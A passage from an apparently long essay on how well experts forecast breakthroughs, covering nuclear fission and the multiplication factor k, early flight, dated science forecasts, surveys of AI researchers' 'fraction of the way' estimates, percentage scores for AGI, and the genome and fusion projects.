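Rutherford may also have said "moonshine" in reaction to newspapers that had been promising limitless power in his name, without meaning to forecast the next decade. New Zealand Geographic's *The importance of being Ernest* quotes one newspaper that announced, on his authority, that splitting the atom might multiply the world's electricity by 160.

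If Jenkin is right, Rutherford foresaw this breakthrough, so the case is weak evidence about how well experts foresee breakthroughs. Ord replies that the public would still have been wrong to trust him. The 2020 blog post accepts this, but only for subjects where experts might want to avoid drawing attention to a danger.

### From Szilard's idea to Fermi's ten per cent

The physicist Leo Szilard read the report in *The Times* and found it irritating. By his own account, he was waiting to cross Southampton Row in London when he thought of a way round the problem. Neutrons have no charge, so a nucleus doesn't repel them. If some element gave off two neutrons for each one it absorbed, those two could split two more nuclei, then four, and so on, in a nuclear chain reaction. Ord writes in his main text that Szilard had the idea the next morning, but acknowledges in a footnote that people dispute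 both the timing and how much of the puzzle Szilard had solved.

Szilard patented the idea of a nuclear chain reaction in 1934 without knowing which element could sustain one, and he spent years looking. On 21 December 1938 he wrote to the British Admiralty, which held the patent in secret, saying there was no longer any point in keeping it. That week in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann were writing up an experiment in which neutrons had turned uranium into barium, an element with a little over half its mass. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch soon explained that the uranium nucleus had split in two, a process they called fission.

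Szilard's case is a better example than Rutherford's "moonshine" remark. Szilard wanted a chain reaction to be possible, knew exactly what to look for and had no motive for hiding it from the Admiralty, yet he gave up within days of the discovery he needed. Enrico Fermi's group in Rome had split uranium in 1934 but thought it had made new, heavier elements.

Early in 1939, Szilard sent the physicist Isidor Rabi to ask Fermi about a chain reaction in uranium. Fermi called it a "remote possibility" and, when Rabi asked what he meant, said ten per cent. Rabi answered that ten per cent is not remote if we may die of it. Less than four years later, Fermi was running the first reactor. We know of the exchange mainly from the later recollections of Szilard, who had turned out to be right, so like Wright's fifty-year prediction, it was reported after the outcome was known.

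If Szilard remembered it correctly, Fermi did not make an obvious mistake. Events that a good forecaster gives a 10% chance should happen one time in ten, and nobody can tell from a single case whether this was one of those times. The estimate does count slightly against him, because a colleague who had said 50% would have given five times as much probability to what happened. But someone who took "remote possibility" to mean one in a thousand would have given it a hundredth of the probability Fermi did, so most of the apparent error comes from the phrase.

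Fermi soon had better evidence. By the spring of 1939, groups in Paris and New York, including his, had found that a uranium nucleus releases two or three neutrons on average when it splits.

### Counting neutrons

Each fission releases two or three neutrons, which would be plenty to sustain a chain reaction if they all split another nucleus, but most don't. Some escape from the pile, and others are absorbed by impurities or by uranium that does not split. Fermi therefore needed the multiplication factor, k, which is the average number of neutrons in one generation for each neutron in the generation before. If k is below 1, the reaction dies out. With a k of 0.87, a hundred neutrons become 87, then about 76, and after twenty generations about 6 remain. If k is above 1, the number of neutrons grows until something stops it.

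Fermi could estimate k without building a reactor. His group stacked graphite bricks and uranium oxide into a pile too small to sustain a reaction, put a neutron source at the bottom and measured how quickly the number of neutrons fell with height. From this they calculated what k would be in a pile so large that almost no neutrons escaped. In 1941 they got about 0.87. They then used purer graphite and uranium in a different arrangement, and by the summer of 1942 their estimate was slightly above 1, which meant that a large enough pile would work. On 2 December 1942 they finished one in a squash court at the University of Chicago, and its k reached about 1.0006.

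For more than a year, then, Fermi had a number that measured how far he was from a breakthrough, and he knew the exact value it had to reach. He could see what was holding him up, but he could not work out a date from the number, because the date depended on how soon factories could deliver clean graphite and uranium metal.

Yudkowsky suggested that a reactor probably still felt fifty years away to anyone outside the project when the pile was already running. The 2020 blog post responds that no clear evidence is known either way about what such people believed. There is some evidence that people who had followed the subject were less far off. Physicists published about a hundred papers on fission in 1939 alone, and the *New York Times* ran a front-page story on uranium as a power source in May 1940. Then American physicists stopped publishing on fission, and the project became secret. Harry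 Truman learned of the bomb only when he became president, after less than three months as vice president, but that was more because of wartime secrecy than because the science was hard to foresee.

### When the distance became measurable

The nuclear story suggests that, as a rule, nobody can measure how far away a breakthrough is until the main unknown is solved, and that the remaining work is then an engineering problem that can be measured. The table compares what researchers could measure in both stories with what they still lacked.

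| Date | What they could measure | What was still missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1900–01 | Lift, drag and gliding angle of a full-size glider | The reason for the poor lift, and a safe way to turn |
| December 1901 | Lift and drag of almost any wing shape | A safe way to turn |
| End of 1902 | The thrust and power that a machine of given weight needs | A suitable engine and propellers |
| 1933–38 | Energy released when one nucleus splits | A reaction that gives off more neutrons than it uses |
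| Spring 1939 | Neutrons given off per fission | Proof that enough of them survive |
| 1941–42 | k | Purer materials and a bigger pile |

The rule fits nuclear energy well. Before December 1938, Szilard had no useful measure of progress. He could have counted the elements he had tested, but he might have tested them all and found that none worked. Within about three years of the discovery of fission, Fermi could measure progress using k, the neutron multiplication factor.

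It fits flight badly. The Wrights and others had good numbers before they had solved control. In 1894 Hiram Maxim, the inventor of the machine gun, lifted a four-ton steam-driven machine a few inches off its rails, and in 1896 Langley flew a large steam-powered model without a pilot. Both machines showed that wings and engines were improving, regardless of progress on steering. In 1901 Wilbur Wright said publicly that control was the missing piece, and he was mostly right. This counts against Yudkowsky's view that researchers are unlikely to know which pieces they lack until they have them all. It doesn't refute that view, because Wright also thought the wings were more or less solved when he was using a coefficient that was too high by half.

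Having measurements did not keep Wright from despair either. He had measured his lift at a third of what he needed, but much of the shortfall came from a mistake in the calculation, and a few weeks of tests in a simple wind tunnel were enough to correct it. A gap can be easy to measure and still be a poor guide to how much work is left. Fermi's gap was a better guide because he understood what caused it.

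Flight was also easier to split into separate problems. Someone could improve an engine without knowing how to steer. A chain reaction depended on one fact, whether some element multiplies neutrons, and until someone found that out, progress on graphite would have meant very little. Before applying the rule to another field, a forecaster should ask whether that field is more like flight or the chain reaction.

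### How people chose these cases

Even if all the stories were accurate, they would show that an expert can be badly wrong about a breakthrough, but not how often that happens.

The blog post's main objection is that Ord and Yudkowsky did not pick their cases at random from all expert forecasts about technology. More likely they looked for failures, or already knew of some because other people had looked. Anyone who looks for failures will find a few, almost as easily if experts are right 99% of the time as if they are right 1% of the time. If experts have made a thousand confident predictions that something would not happen soon, and 99% were correct, ten were still wrong. Nobody compiles the correct ones, because they are dull, but ten mistakes are more than enough for a list like Business Jet Traveler's *5 Bad Past Predictions about Aviation*. That list includes Wright's prediction of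 fifty years and a 1903 *New York Times* editorial predicting that a flying machine would take one to ten million years.

Some quotations on such lists may not be real. Yudkowsky linked to a page of famous people declaring flight impossible, and the blog post quickly checked the first and last quotations on it. It confirmed the first, but found the last only on other pages of inspirational quotations, none of which gave a source. Pessimism about flight was certainly common. Smithsonian's *The Flight Forebears* quotes a 1909 legal deposition in which Wilbur Wright recalled that people had treated human flight as "the standard of impossibility". But that was a common saying, and the people who used it were mostly not experts on flying.

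In the comments on the blog post, one reader disputed the claim that Rutherford's mistake was less surprising because it provoked Szilard. The reader argued that the episode shows how unpredictable technology is, since Rutherford could hardly have expected his remark to set off the discovery. And if confident dismissals regularly provoked people into refuting them, the reader added, the biggest dangers would come from the things experts ruled out. The person who replied largely accepted this but did not agree that forecasts usually backfire.

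Another commenter did not think the ten per cent estimate vindicated Fermi. If experts say "remote" when they privately believe ten per cent, the public can't tell from their words whether a technology is close. Fermi had also leaned towards thinking a chain reaction impossible four years before he ran one, so he must have lacked most of the relevant facts. The second point seems right and is a good argument for wide ranges of dates. The first problem is easy to fix by asking experts for a number, as Rabi did with Fermi.

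Someone else objected that a determined critic can always find an excuse for a bad forecast, such as that it was private, badly worded or about a secret project. Ordinary 20th-century predictions probably had just as many flaws, and today's experts may be no better at stating theirs. The objection is serious because if we excuse every failure, we should also exclude successes that were private or vague, which may leave few forecasts to count.

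Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, made the most useful reply, which is that even hand-picked cases can be informative if they come from a small set. If history contains only about a hundred technologies as important as flight and nuclear weapons, and those two surprised nearly everyone, then at least 2% of such technologies come as a surprise. The true share could be much higher, since nobody has checked the other 98.

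But his 2% concerns only technologies that did arrive. People who hear an expert say that a breakthrough is far off usually want to know how often such statements are wrong. To work that out, we also need to count the technologies that experts called distant and that stayed distant, which a list of important inventions leaves out by definition.

### Forecasts with better records

Some forecasts of discoveries named a date in advance, so we can check them instead of relying on anecdotes. In September 2010, Samuel Arbesman, who studies how science grows, and the astronomer Gregory Laughlin predicted when astronomers would announce the first Earth-like planet around another star. They scored every known planet from 0 to 1, based on its mass and probable temperature, and extended the upward trend in the best scores. They then repeated the calculation on many random samples of the data to see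 how much the predicted date varied. The most likely date was early May 2011.

Whether they were right depends on which planet counts:

- Gliese 581g, announced on 29 September 2010, had at least three times the mass of the Earth and seemed to be at the right distance from its star. The forecast would then have been about seven months too late. But a Swiss team could not find the planet in its own data, and a study in 2014 blamed the signal on activity in the star.
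- Kepler-22b, announced in December 2011, does exist. The forecast would have been seven months too early. The planet is more than twice as wide as the Earth, however, and may not be rocky.
- Kepler-186f, announced in April 2014, is close to the Earth in size, which would make the forecast three years too early. Nobody has measured its mass.

Even a three-year error would be small for a prediction about a scientific breakthrough. But this was an easy kind of discovery to predict, because it required no new idea. Astronomers already knew how to find planets, they were finding smaller ones every year, and NASA had launched a telescope in 2009 to look for planets the size of the Earth. The case shows that people can predict when a discovery will come if a measured trend leads up to it, but that they can argue about the result for years if they haven't defined the target precisely.

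The search for gravitational waves provides evidence both for and against the idea that breakthroughs can be anticipated. Einstein predicted these ripples in space in 1916. In 1981 the physicist Kip Thorne, one of the founders of the American detector LIGO, bet the astrophysicist Jeremiah Ostriker that somebody would detect them before the year 2000, and lost. In 2010 the teams behind LIGO and its European partner Virgo used what astronomers knew about pairs of neutron stars to estimate how often detectors would see them collide. They estimated about one collision in fifty years for the existing detectors and about forty a year for the upgraded ones at full sensitivity, with a plausible range of 0.4 to 400 a year for the upgrade.

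The jump is so large because a detector that is ten times as sensitive can detect the same collision from ten times as far away, so it covers a thousand times the volume of space. The old detectors found nothing, as expected. The upgraded LIGO detected its first gravitational wave, from two black holes, on 14 September 2015, just before its first official run was due to begin. It first detected a collision of neutron stars in August 2017. So physicists predicted roughly when they would succeed, but not quite what they would find first.

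Thorne was as expert in 1981 as his colleagues were in 2010, but by 2010 the physicists had a working detector, a design for a better one and a calculation of how many events a detector of a given sensitivity would find. Their position was like Fermi's in 1941, while Thorne's bet also depended on technology and funding that did not yet exist.

Mathematics has nothing like a detector on which to base a forecast. In a lecture in about 1920, David Hilbert, the leading mathematician of his day, is supposed to have ranked three unsolved problems by how soon they would be solved. He hoped to live to see a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. He thought the youngest people in the room might see a proof of Fermat's last theorem, but that nobody present would see a proof that 2 raised to the power √2 is transcendental, meaning that it does not solve any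 polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients. The order turned out to be the reverse. Rodion Kuzmin proved the result about 2 to the power √2 in 1930, 13 years before Hilbert died, Andrew Wiles completed his proof of Fermat's last theorem in 1994, and the Riemann hypothesis is still open.

The story is weak evidence. It comes from the mathematician Carl Ludwig Siegel, who attended the lecture and later worked on the third problem. Someone ranking three problems at random would get them exactly backwards one time in six. Hilbert's middle guess was also not absurd, since a student who was 20 at the lecture would have been 94 when Wiles finished. The story does illustrate how little an expert has to go on when nobody can measure how close a problem is to being solved, since Hilbert had only his feeling for which problems looked hard.

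### What to ask about an example

A reader who meets one of these stories, or a new one about AI, can ask four things:

- Who said it, and to whom? Wright complaining to his brother and Wright lecturing to engineers gave different impressions of the same problem in the same season.
- When did somebody first write it down? If that was after the outcome, the story has had time to improve.
- What event did the speaker mean, by what date and with what probability? "Remote" turned out to mean 10%, and "moonshine" may have applied only to protons.
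- How did the person telling the story choose it? It matters whether they would have kept the example if the forecast had come true.

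## Testing a claim to be some percentage of the way there

A kettle that started at 20°C and has now reached 60°C is halfway to boiling. If that took two minutes, it needs about two more. People make the same kind of calculation when they say that a field is 5% or 60% of the way to a breakthrough and work out a date from that. It works for the kettle because three conditions hold:

- We know the endpoint. Water boils at 100°C.
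- The unit adds up. Each degree is as big a step as the one before, so 40 degrees are half of 80.
- We know the rate. The element supplies about the same heat throughout.

The first two conditions are enough for a percentage, but a date needs all three.

The unit is the easiest to overlook. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who gets 4, but it would be absurd to call them 50% better. The score is an exact count of right answers, but nobody knows how much ability each answer represents. *AI benchmarking has a Y axis problem* (Vaintrob, 2026) concludes that scores on a mixed set of tasks can roughly rank AI models but can't support claims about a "fraction of the way to AGI". Choosing different tasks would stretch some parts of the scale and squeeze others,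 much as changing the weather words in Miller's example changed which theory looked closer to the truth.

### Hanson's question to AI researchers

The economist Robin Hanson worked in AI from 1985 to 1993 and went back to one of the field's conferences in 2012. In a blog post about it, *AI Progress Estimate*, he guessed that over 20 years the areas he knew best had come 5–10% of the way from where they started to human-level ability. A few other veterans he asked there roughly agreed and had not noticed any acceleration.

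At a constant rate, a field that covers 5% to 10% of the distance in 20 years needs 200 to 400 years to cover all of it. In the post, Hanson concluded only that at least a century remained at current rates, and perhaps many centuries. In his 2016 book *The Age of Em*, he estimated that half of the subfields would need two to four centuries.

Hanson kept asking researchers until 2017. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014, later updated) lists their answers. Melanie Mitchell said 5% for reasoning by analogy, Claire Cardie said 20% for language, and Aaron Dollar said less than 1% for robots that grasp objects. Boi Faltings said that programs for constraint satisfaction, which covers problems like drawing up a timetable, had already passed human level 20 years earlier. Hanson sensibly asked people to judge their field as researchers had conceived it at the start of the period, because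 anyone looking back can define the field by whatever went well.

It did not give his respondents a common unit, though. In 2013 Cardie said language had come 20% of the distance in 20 years. At that rate, the whole distance would take 100 years. In 2016 Henry Kautz said 10% for language, which implies 200 years, although he had seen a noticeable acceleration in the last five years. Their 20-year periods overlapped by 17 years, so they probably meant different things by "distance". Another respondent, Timothy Meese, studied early vision in humans, so his 5% may refer to progress in understanding human sight rather than in machine vision.

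### The same question in a larger survey

In a similar survey in 2016, AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers how long they had worked in their subfield and how much of the distance to human-level performance it had covered since they started. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI), published in 2020, extended each answer in a straight line to estimate when the subfield would reach human level, then took the median estimate. This method assumes that progress continues at its past average rate and that human-level AI arrives when the median subfield reaches human level.

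| Whose answers | Number of answers | Median years left from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson's experts | about 15 | 372 |
| Everyone in the 2016 survey | 107 | 36 |
| At least 20 years in their subfield | 8 | 142 |
| At least 10 years | 38 | 86 |
| Less than 10 years | 69 | 24 |
| Answered about machine learning as a whole | 69 | 32 |
| Answered about a narrow subfield | 70 | 44 |

The figure of 372 is less precise than it looks, because it depends on an answer of 5% in 2012. Covering 5% of the way in 20 years implies 400 years in total, and subtracting those 20 years and the eight from 2012 to 2020 leaves 372. An answer of 10% in the same year would have given 172.

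Experience explains part of the gap between 372 and 36 years. Hanson asked only people with at least 20 years in their field, and the few such people in the 2016 survey also gave answers that implied a long wait. One possible reason is that progress was speeding up, as 67% of the 2016 respondents believed. Suppose a field covers 10% of the distance in fifteen slow years and another 10% in the next five. Someone who worked through all 20 years would see average progress of 1% a year and expect the remaining 80% to take 80 years. A colleague who joined for the last five would see 2% a year and expect it to take 40.

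AI Impacts also suggests that newcomers may overrate recent progress. Eight people are too few to show which explanation is right. The surveys also covered different subfields. Hanson's included knowledge representation and reasoning by analogy, which nobody in the 2016 survey named.

In the last two rows of the table, people who answered about machine learning as a whole implied an earlier date for reaching human level than people who answered about its parts, even though the whole field can hardly get there before its parts do. The counts of 69 and 70 also add up to more than 107, so either the groups overlap or one of the numbers is wrong.

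Respondents to the 2016 survey also estimated directly when AI would have a 50% chance of reaching human level. Their median answer was 40 years, which again gives 2056. This is weak confirmation, because the same people answered both questions and other ways of asking for the date gave less consistent results.

### What happened to the subfields

Hanson published his post in August 2012. That autumn a deep neural network won the ImageNet image recognition contest by a wide margin, and much of the field soon changed its methods, which put his "current rates" out of date within months.

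At the rate Cardie's answer implies, language software would be about a third of the way to human level in 2026 and would get there in about 2093. But Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, declared the usual kind of reasoning test obsolete in *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (May 2026). These tests use text-only questions that are easy to mark and that human experts can answer in a few hours. Epoch AI reports that models have caught up on many of them, including one made of graduate-level science questions. Such tests don't cover everything people do with language, but the one-third figure is still very hard to believe.

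Machine vision has also moved quickly. The demonstration that most impressed Hanson at the conference was a program that described short videos in one sentence each. Human judges found that 26.7% of its sentences were true and only 7.9% described something important in the video. Chatbots now describe videos routinely, though they still make mistakes.

Reasoning by analogy is harder to judge. Mitchell is known for letter puzzles such as "if *abc* changes to *abd*, what does *ijk* change to?" In 2023 psychologists reported that the language model GPT-3 solved such puzzles at least as well as students. Mitchell and Martha Lewis then tested people and models on puzzles that used a reordered alphabet, and found that people coped well while the models of the time did much worse. Both results suggest far more than another 5% of progress since 2012, but the second suggests that less of it is general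 ability than the first does. Dollar's pessimism about robotics has held up better, and few people would claim that a robot handles unfamiliar objects as deftly as a person.

Twenty years is too short a record for Hanson's method if AI advances in bursts. A defender of the method could argue that AI has always advanced this way, and that a long average deliberately includes the slow periods because another one may follow. That's possible, but the record would then have to be long enough to contain several bursts.

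### Progress that compounds

In 2021 Mark Xu, drawing on interviews with the researcher Carl Shulman, argued that this kind of forecast shouldn't assume progress follows a straight line. Suppose you invest one dollar at 10% a year and want $10 billion. You will have $1 billion, a tenth of the total, after about 217 years, and the other nine-tenths will take only about 24 years more. If you had multiplied 217 by ten, you would have predicted a wait of 2,170 years, about nine times the actual 241.

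You could instead count how many times your money has grown tenfold. Going from $1 to $10 billion takes ten such steps of about 24 years each, so after the first you are 10% of the way there, and you can use that percentage to predict the date. Only the unit of measurement differs between the two cases.

Xu and Shulman thought AI might resemble the investment because researchers' computing power had been growing exponentially. In the 20 years before Hanson's question it grew about a thousandfold. His respondents' 5–10% therefore describes what researchers achieved while computing power grew that much, and anyone who extends their rate for centuries is assuming that the growth continues too. Xu and Shulman worked out what this means for the 372-year figure:

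1. If the world economy grows by 3.5% a year, spending on the largest AI system rises by a factor of about 10^5.
2. If the price of computing falls tenfold every 7.7 years, each dollar buys about 10^48 times as much.
3. Together, this gives about 10^53 times as much computing to train a single system.

OpenAI used about 10^23 operations to train GPT-3, so the total would be about 10^76. Xu and Shulman acknowledged that this is physically impossible, and it is far more than they think evolution needed to produce the human brain. They concluded that the respondents' percentages would have to rise faster as computing grew, with most of the apparent progress coming near the end. Evolution gives some support to this. Most people would probably rate an AI with a chimpanzee's abilities as much less than 90% of the way to human level, but more than 99% of the history of life had passed before chimpanzees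 appeared.

One reply is that computing may not be the bottleneck. If nobody knows how to build AGI, 10^53 times as much computing might not help. Hanson can't easily make this reply, because he has suggested that better hardware drives much of the progress in algorithms by letting researchers try more ideas. Others can use it to defend the possibility of a very long wait, but it doesn't justify extrapolating in a straight line. If AGI depends on an idea that nobody has had, the time that earlier ideas took to cover 5% of the way gives little reason to expect this one in any particular century.

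The investment example also doesn't show that AGI is close. For several years developers increased the computing used for the largest models about tenfold a year, which nobody could afford to do for 30 years. Even the estimates of 32 and 36 years therefore depend on growth that can't last, and progress may slow if investment does.

### Climbing a tree to reach the moon

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an early critic of AI, doubted that its successes were steps toward the goal. In 1965 he responded to two researchers who had defined progress as movement toward the ultimate goal. He wrote that by that definition, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress toward reaching the moon. Dreyfus later called this mistake the "first-step fallacy" and credited the name to the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel.

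The man in the tree can accurately calculate what percentage of the way to the moon he has climbed, because distances can be added together. The moon is about 384,000 kilometres away, so at the top of a 20-metre tree he has covered about 0.000005% of the distance. He can also time his climb and calculate a rate. But a forecast based on that rate fails because he can't climb past the top of the tree. The rate of progress so far may not hold for the rest of the way, and a forecaster needs one that will.

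Climbing a tree is an absurd way to try to reach the moon because trees can only grow so tall, not because the climb is short. Robert Goddard's first liquid-fuelled rocket rose about 12 metres in March 1926, which is lower than many trees, and 43 years later much larger liquid-fuelled rockets took people to the moon. To see in 1926 that the rocket was the better bet, someone had to ask what limits each method. No tree grows much taller than 115 metres. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky had published an equation in 1903 that relates a rocket's final speed to the speed of its exhaust and the share of its weight that is fuel. Engineers could use it to work out that a rocket built in stages could go fast enough to reach the moon.

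AI researchers have no equation like Tsiolkovsky's for AGI, but other evidence could show that their approach can't work. The strongest evidence would be a proof. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that the simplest neural networks, with one layer of adjustable connections, can't learn to tell whether exactly one of two inputs is on, however long they train. But the proof didn't rule out very similar networks with an extra layer, which can learn to do this.

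A specific failure that persists while everything else improves would be weaker evidence against a path. For example, if each new model scored higher on exams but none retained information from earlier conversations, a sceptic could reasonably suspect that memory needs a different method. Steeply rising costs would also count against a path, although people can sometimes afford them for a long time.

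Critics have to say in advance what an approach cannot achieve. Dreyfus wrote in 1965 that no program could play even amateur chess, and two years later a program beat him. He could reply that a machine searching through moves isn't thinking as a person does, and many people would agree. But if no result would have changed his mind, his comparison of AI research to climbing a tree to reach the moon only expressed his doubts.

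### A score out of 100 for AGI

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) may be the most careful attempt to express AI's progress toward AGI as a percentage. It defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of "a well-educated adult". To measure this, it adapts ten broad abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from about a century of intelligence test data. Each ability is worth up to 10 points out of 100.

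Each ability has smaller parts. Long-term memory storage, for instance, gives 4 points for linking pieces of information, such as a face and a name, 3 for recalling the gist of a story or film, and 3 for recalling things exactly. Hendrycks and colleagues applied the scheme to two of OpenAI's models:

| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
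| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

This gives AGI a much clearer endpoint than it usually has. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* quotes the computer scientist Arseny Moskvichev as saying that "we don't know what we want" and so have no roadmap and no reliable way to recognise AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues do specify a goal, but a score of 100 means mastery of every area tested, which is more than a college degree implies, and they don't report what a sample of educated adults would score.

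The scoring also depends partly on the evaluator's judgment. Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks instead of a fixed set of questions so that evaluators can use the best tests available, and they accept that different people may arrive at different totals. Some of their sample questions seem easier than intended. One, meant to test memory for a long film, asks who in *Wicked* took credit for levitating a character. A model that had read a plot summary could answer it without seeing the film.

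The bigger problem is that the percentage depends on how the abilities are weighted. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth, but they say other weights could be reasonable. GPT-5 would score 97% (29 points out of 30) if only knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics counted, and 0% if only storing new memories counted. Hendrycks and colleagues also warn that the total could be misleading, because a model with 90% overall and 0% for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing the scores for all ten abilities alongside the total.

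### Averages that punish weakness

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that an ordinary average lets a strong ability make up for a missing one. He instead uses a family of averages that depend on a number p. He raises each score to the power p, takes the ordinary average, and raises the result to the power 1/p. This gives the ordinary average when p = 1, and the weakest scores matter more as p falls. The formula is undefined at p = 0, so there he uses the geometric mean, which for ten scores is the tenth root of their product.

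Fourati averages the results for every p from −1 to 1, which lowers GPT-4's score from 27% to 7%. GPT-5's score drops to 24% from the 58% he uses as its starting score.

He notes that his figures are close to the models' scores on some difficult reasoning tests, but with only two models and a few tests, that could easily be a coincidence. His method also replaces zeros with a tiny number, because a single zero would make the geometric mean zero. The choice of number is arbitrary, and it affects the result. With the scores in the table, GPT-5's geometric mean is about 15% if its zero for memory storage becomes a millionth of full marks, and about 39% if it becomes 1%.

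The choice of average greatly affects how large a breakthrough appears. Suppose researchers gave GPT-5 some long-term memory, raising that ability from 0 to 3 points out of 10 and changing nothing else. Its ordinary average would rise from 57% to 60%, while its geometric mean, with the zero set at a millionth, would rise from 15% to about 54%. Fourati may well be right that memory should count for more than 3 percentage points, since people use it in nearly everything they do. But nobody can say how much more without knowing what the model could do with that memory.

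### From a score to a date

GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025, so the score rose 30 points in 29 months. A straight line through those two points reaches 100% in early 2029. But three of the ten abilities (storing memories, retrieving them, and speed) gained nothing between the two models, so a separate line for each of them is flat and never reaches the full 10 points.

Memory storage is the kind of persistent failure a sceptic like Dreyfus would look for. Hendrycks and colleagues call it perhaps the most significant bottleneck. They say developers hide it by letting models read huge amounts of text at once, which takes a lot of computation and doesn't scale to weeks of accumulated experience. They suggest that an added module that keeps adjusting the model as it learns might fix this. The missing 10 points may need only some engineering if that works, but they may need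 a new idea if it doesn't, and we can't estimate how long that would take from the 57 points already scored. Hendrycks and colleagues gave only a cautious forecast, that a score of 100% was unlikely within a year of October 2025.

In August 2026 the website for *A Definition of AGI* still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, although much stronger models had come out since. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) concludes that the models tested in 2025 do not meet the definition, whatever their total scores, because it requires human-level performance across the whole profile.

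In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose doing without a total score. They say that earlier measures, including the one by Hendrycks and colleagues, cover too little of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people. They would give the same tasks to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school, then report the percentage of people that a system outperforms in each of ten faculties. Their list of faculties differs from that of Hendrycks and colleagues. It includes attention, social cognition and a system's knowledge of its own thinking, but mathematics is not a separate faculty.

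This would fix the missing human comparison, but percentiles can't meaningfully be added together either, because overtaking the next 10% of people may take a small improvement near the middle of the range and an enormous one near the top. The proposal also doesn't include scores for real systems yet, because Burnell and colleagues think several faculties, including learning, still lack good tests.

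People also still disagree about the endpoint. On 6 September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, announced that "AGI has arrived", referring to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Gary Marcus, who co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, disagreed, replying that Huang had given no evidence and no definition. According to *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, by the technology advisory firm Forrester, Marcus then argued from ten requirements in a bet of his instead of from the definition he had helped to write. Forrester sided with Huang, using three criteria of its own: learning new skills, collaborating and building tools. It admitted that Astra only just met two of them. Huang, Marcus and Forrester all made their arguments without using the score out of 100.

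### The genome and fusion

The Human Genome Project had a clear endpoint and a good unit for measuring progress. It began in October 1990, with 15 years to read the roughly 3 billion letters of human DNA. In a version of the story popularized by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the project had read only 1% after seven years, and critics said it would need 700 years. By its own count, the project had finished about 180 million letters, or 6%, by October 1998. At that average rate, it would have finished in the 2120s. But it announced a rough draft in June 2000 and declared the job complete in April 2003, more than two years early.

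Kurzweil's explanation is that 1% is only seven doublings from 100%. The arithmetic is right, but progress that has been doubling won't necessarily keep doubling. The project's leaders had better reasons to expect faster progress. They had planned to spend the early years on maps of the genome and on cheaper methods, and by 1998 faster machines were on the way and they had a private competitor, Celera. That autumn they set 2003 as their target, and they met it. They could make a good forecast at 6% because they knew why the rate would rise and because known methods could already read most of the letters.

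The "complete" human genome of 2003 left out about 8%, mostly long repetitive stretches that the researchers could not read. Another group published the missing parts in 2022, so the last 8% took another 19 years, compared with less than 13 for the first 92%.

Fusion researchers also measure their progress with a number, Q, which is the energy a fusion reaction releases divided by the energy put in to heat the fuel. In 1997 JET, a machine in England that used magnets, reached a Q of about 0.67, two-thirds of the way to breaking even. Nobody passed 1 until December 2022, when an American laboratory did it with lasers. Fusion took 25 years to cover the last third of the way to breaking even, whereas the genome project went from 6% to "complete" in less than five years.

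The real goal is a working power station, which requires more than breaking even. In the 2022 experiment, the fuel released about 3.15 megajoules after receiving 2.05 from the lasers, for a Q of about 1.5. But the lasers had drawn some 300 megajoules from the grid, so measured against the electricity used, the experiment was about 1% of the way to breaking even. A power station would also have to run continuously, make some of its own fuel, withstand years of radiation and sell electricity at a price people will pay, none of which Q measures.

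Target dates for fusion have slipped repeatedly. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would learn to control fusion energy within two decades. When governments agreed in 2006 to build ITER, a giant magnetic fusion machine in France, they expected to switch it on in 2016. In 2024 its managers moved the start of research to 2034. Some of the delay comes from technical trouble, but progress also depends on money. In 1976 American planners drew up several schedules for a demonstration power station, each with its own budget. With the largest budget, the station would run by about 1990. With the smallest, they thought a practical reactor might never come, and actual spending in later decades fell below even that.

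## Looking for signs that come before a discovery

Volcanologists watch for small earthquakes and swelling ground, which sometimes give people time to leave, even though nobody can say that a mountain is 60% of the way to an eruption. A forecaster who has no good percentage for a breakthrough might hope for a similar warning. A useful warning has to come before the discovery, be recognizable at the time, and not appear too often when no discovery follows. Researchers have looked for such warnings in people solving puzzles, in neural networks during training, and in the history and publications of whole fields.

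### How close people feel to an answer

In one puzzle, a gardener has to plant four trees so that each is equally far from the other three. People usually try one pattern after another on flat ground, where none of them works, until they think of putting one tree on a mound. Psychologists call this an insight problem because most of the difficulty is in finding the right way to look at it. In algebra, by contrast, students can usually see that each step brings them closer to the answer.

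Metcalfe and Wiebe (1987), in *Intuition in insight and noninsight problem solving*, tested whether people can sense when they are close to solving a problem. In their larger experiment, students spent up to four minutes on each problem. Every 15 seconds they marked a three-centimetre line from cold to hot to show how close they felt to the answer. Thirty-nine students gave usable ratings. In the last minute before a correct answer, the ratings rose gradually for algebra problems but hardly changed for insight problems.

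The results for the two kinds of problem overlap a lot, despite the difference in averages. The reported correlations of about 0.35 mean that if we compare an algebra problem and an insight problem solved by the same student, the ratings rose more on the algebra problem about two-thirds of the time, leaving out ties, compared with half by chance. In a smaller experiment with 19 volunteers, which used step-by-step puzzles instead of algebra, the figure was a little over 60%.

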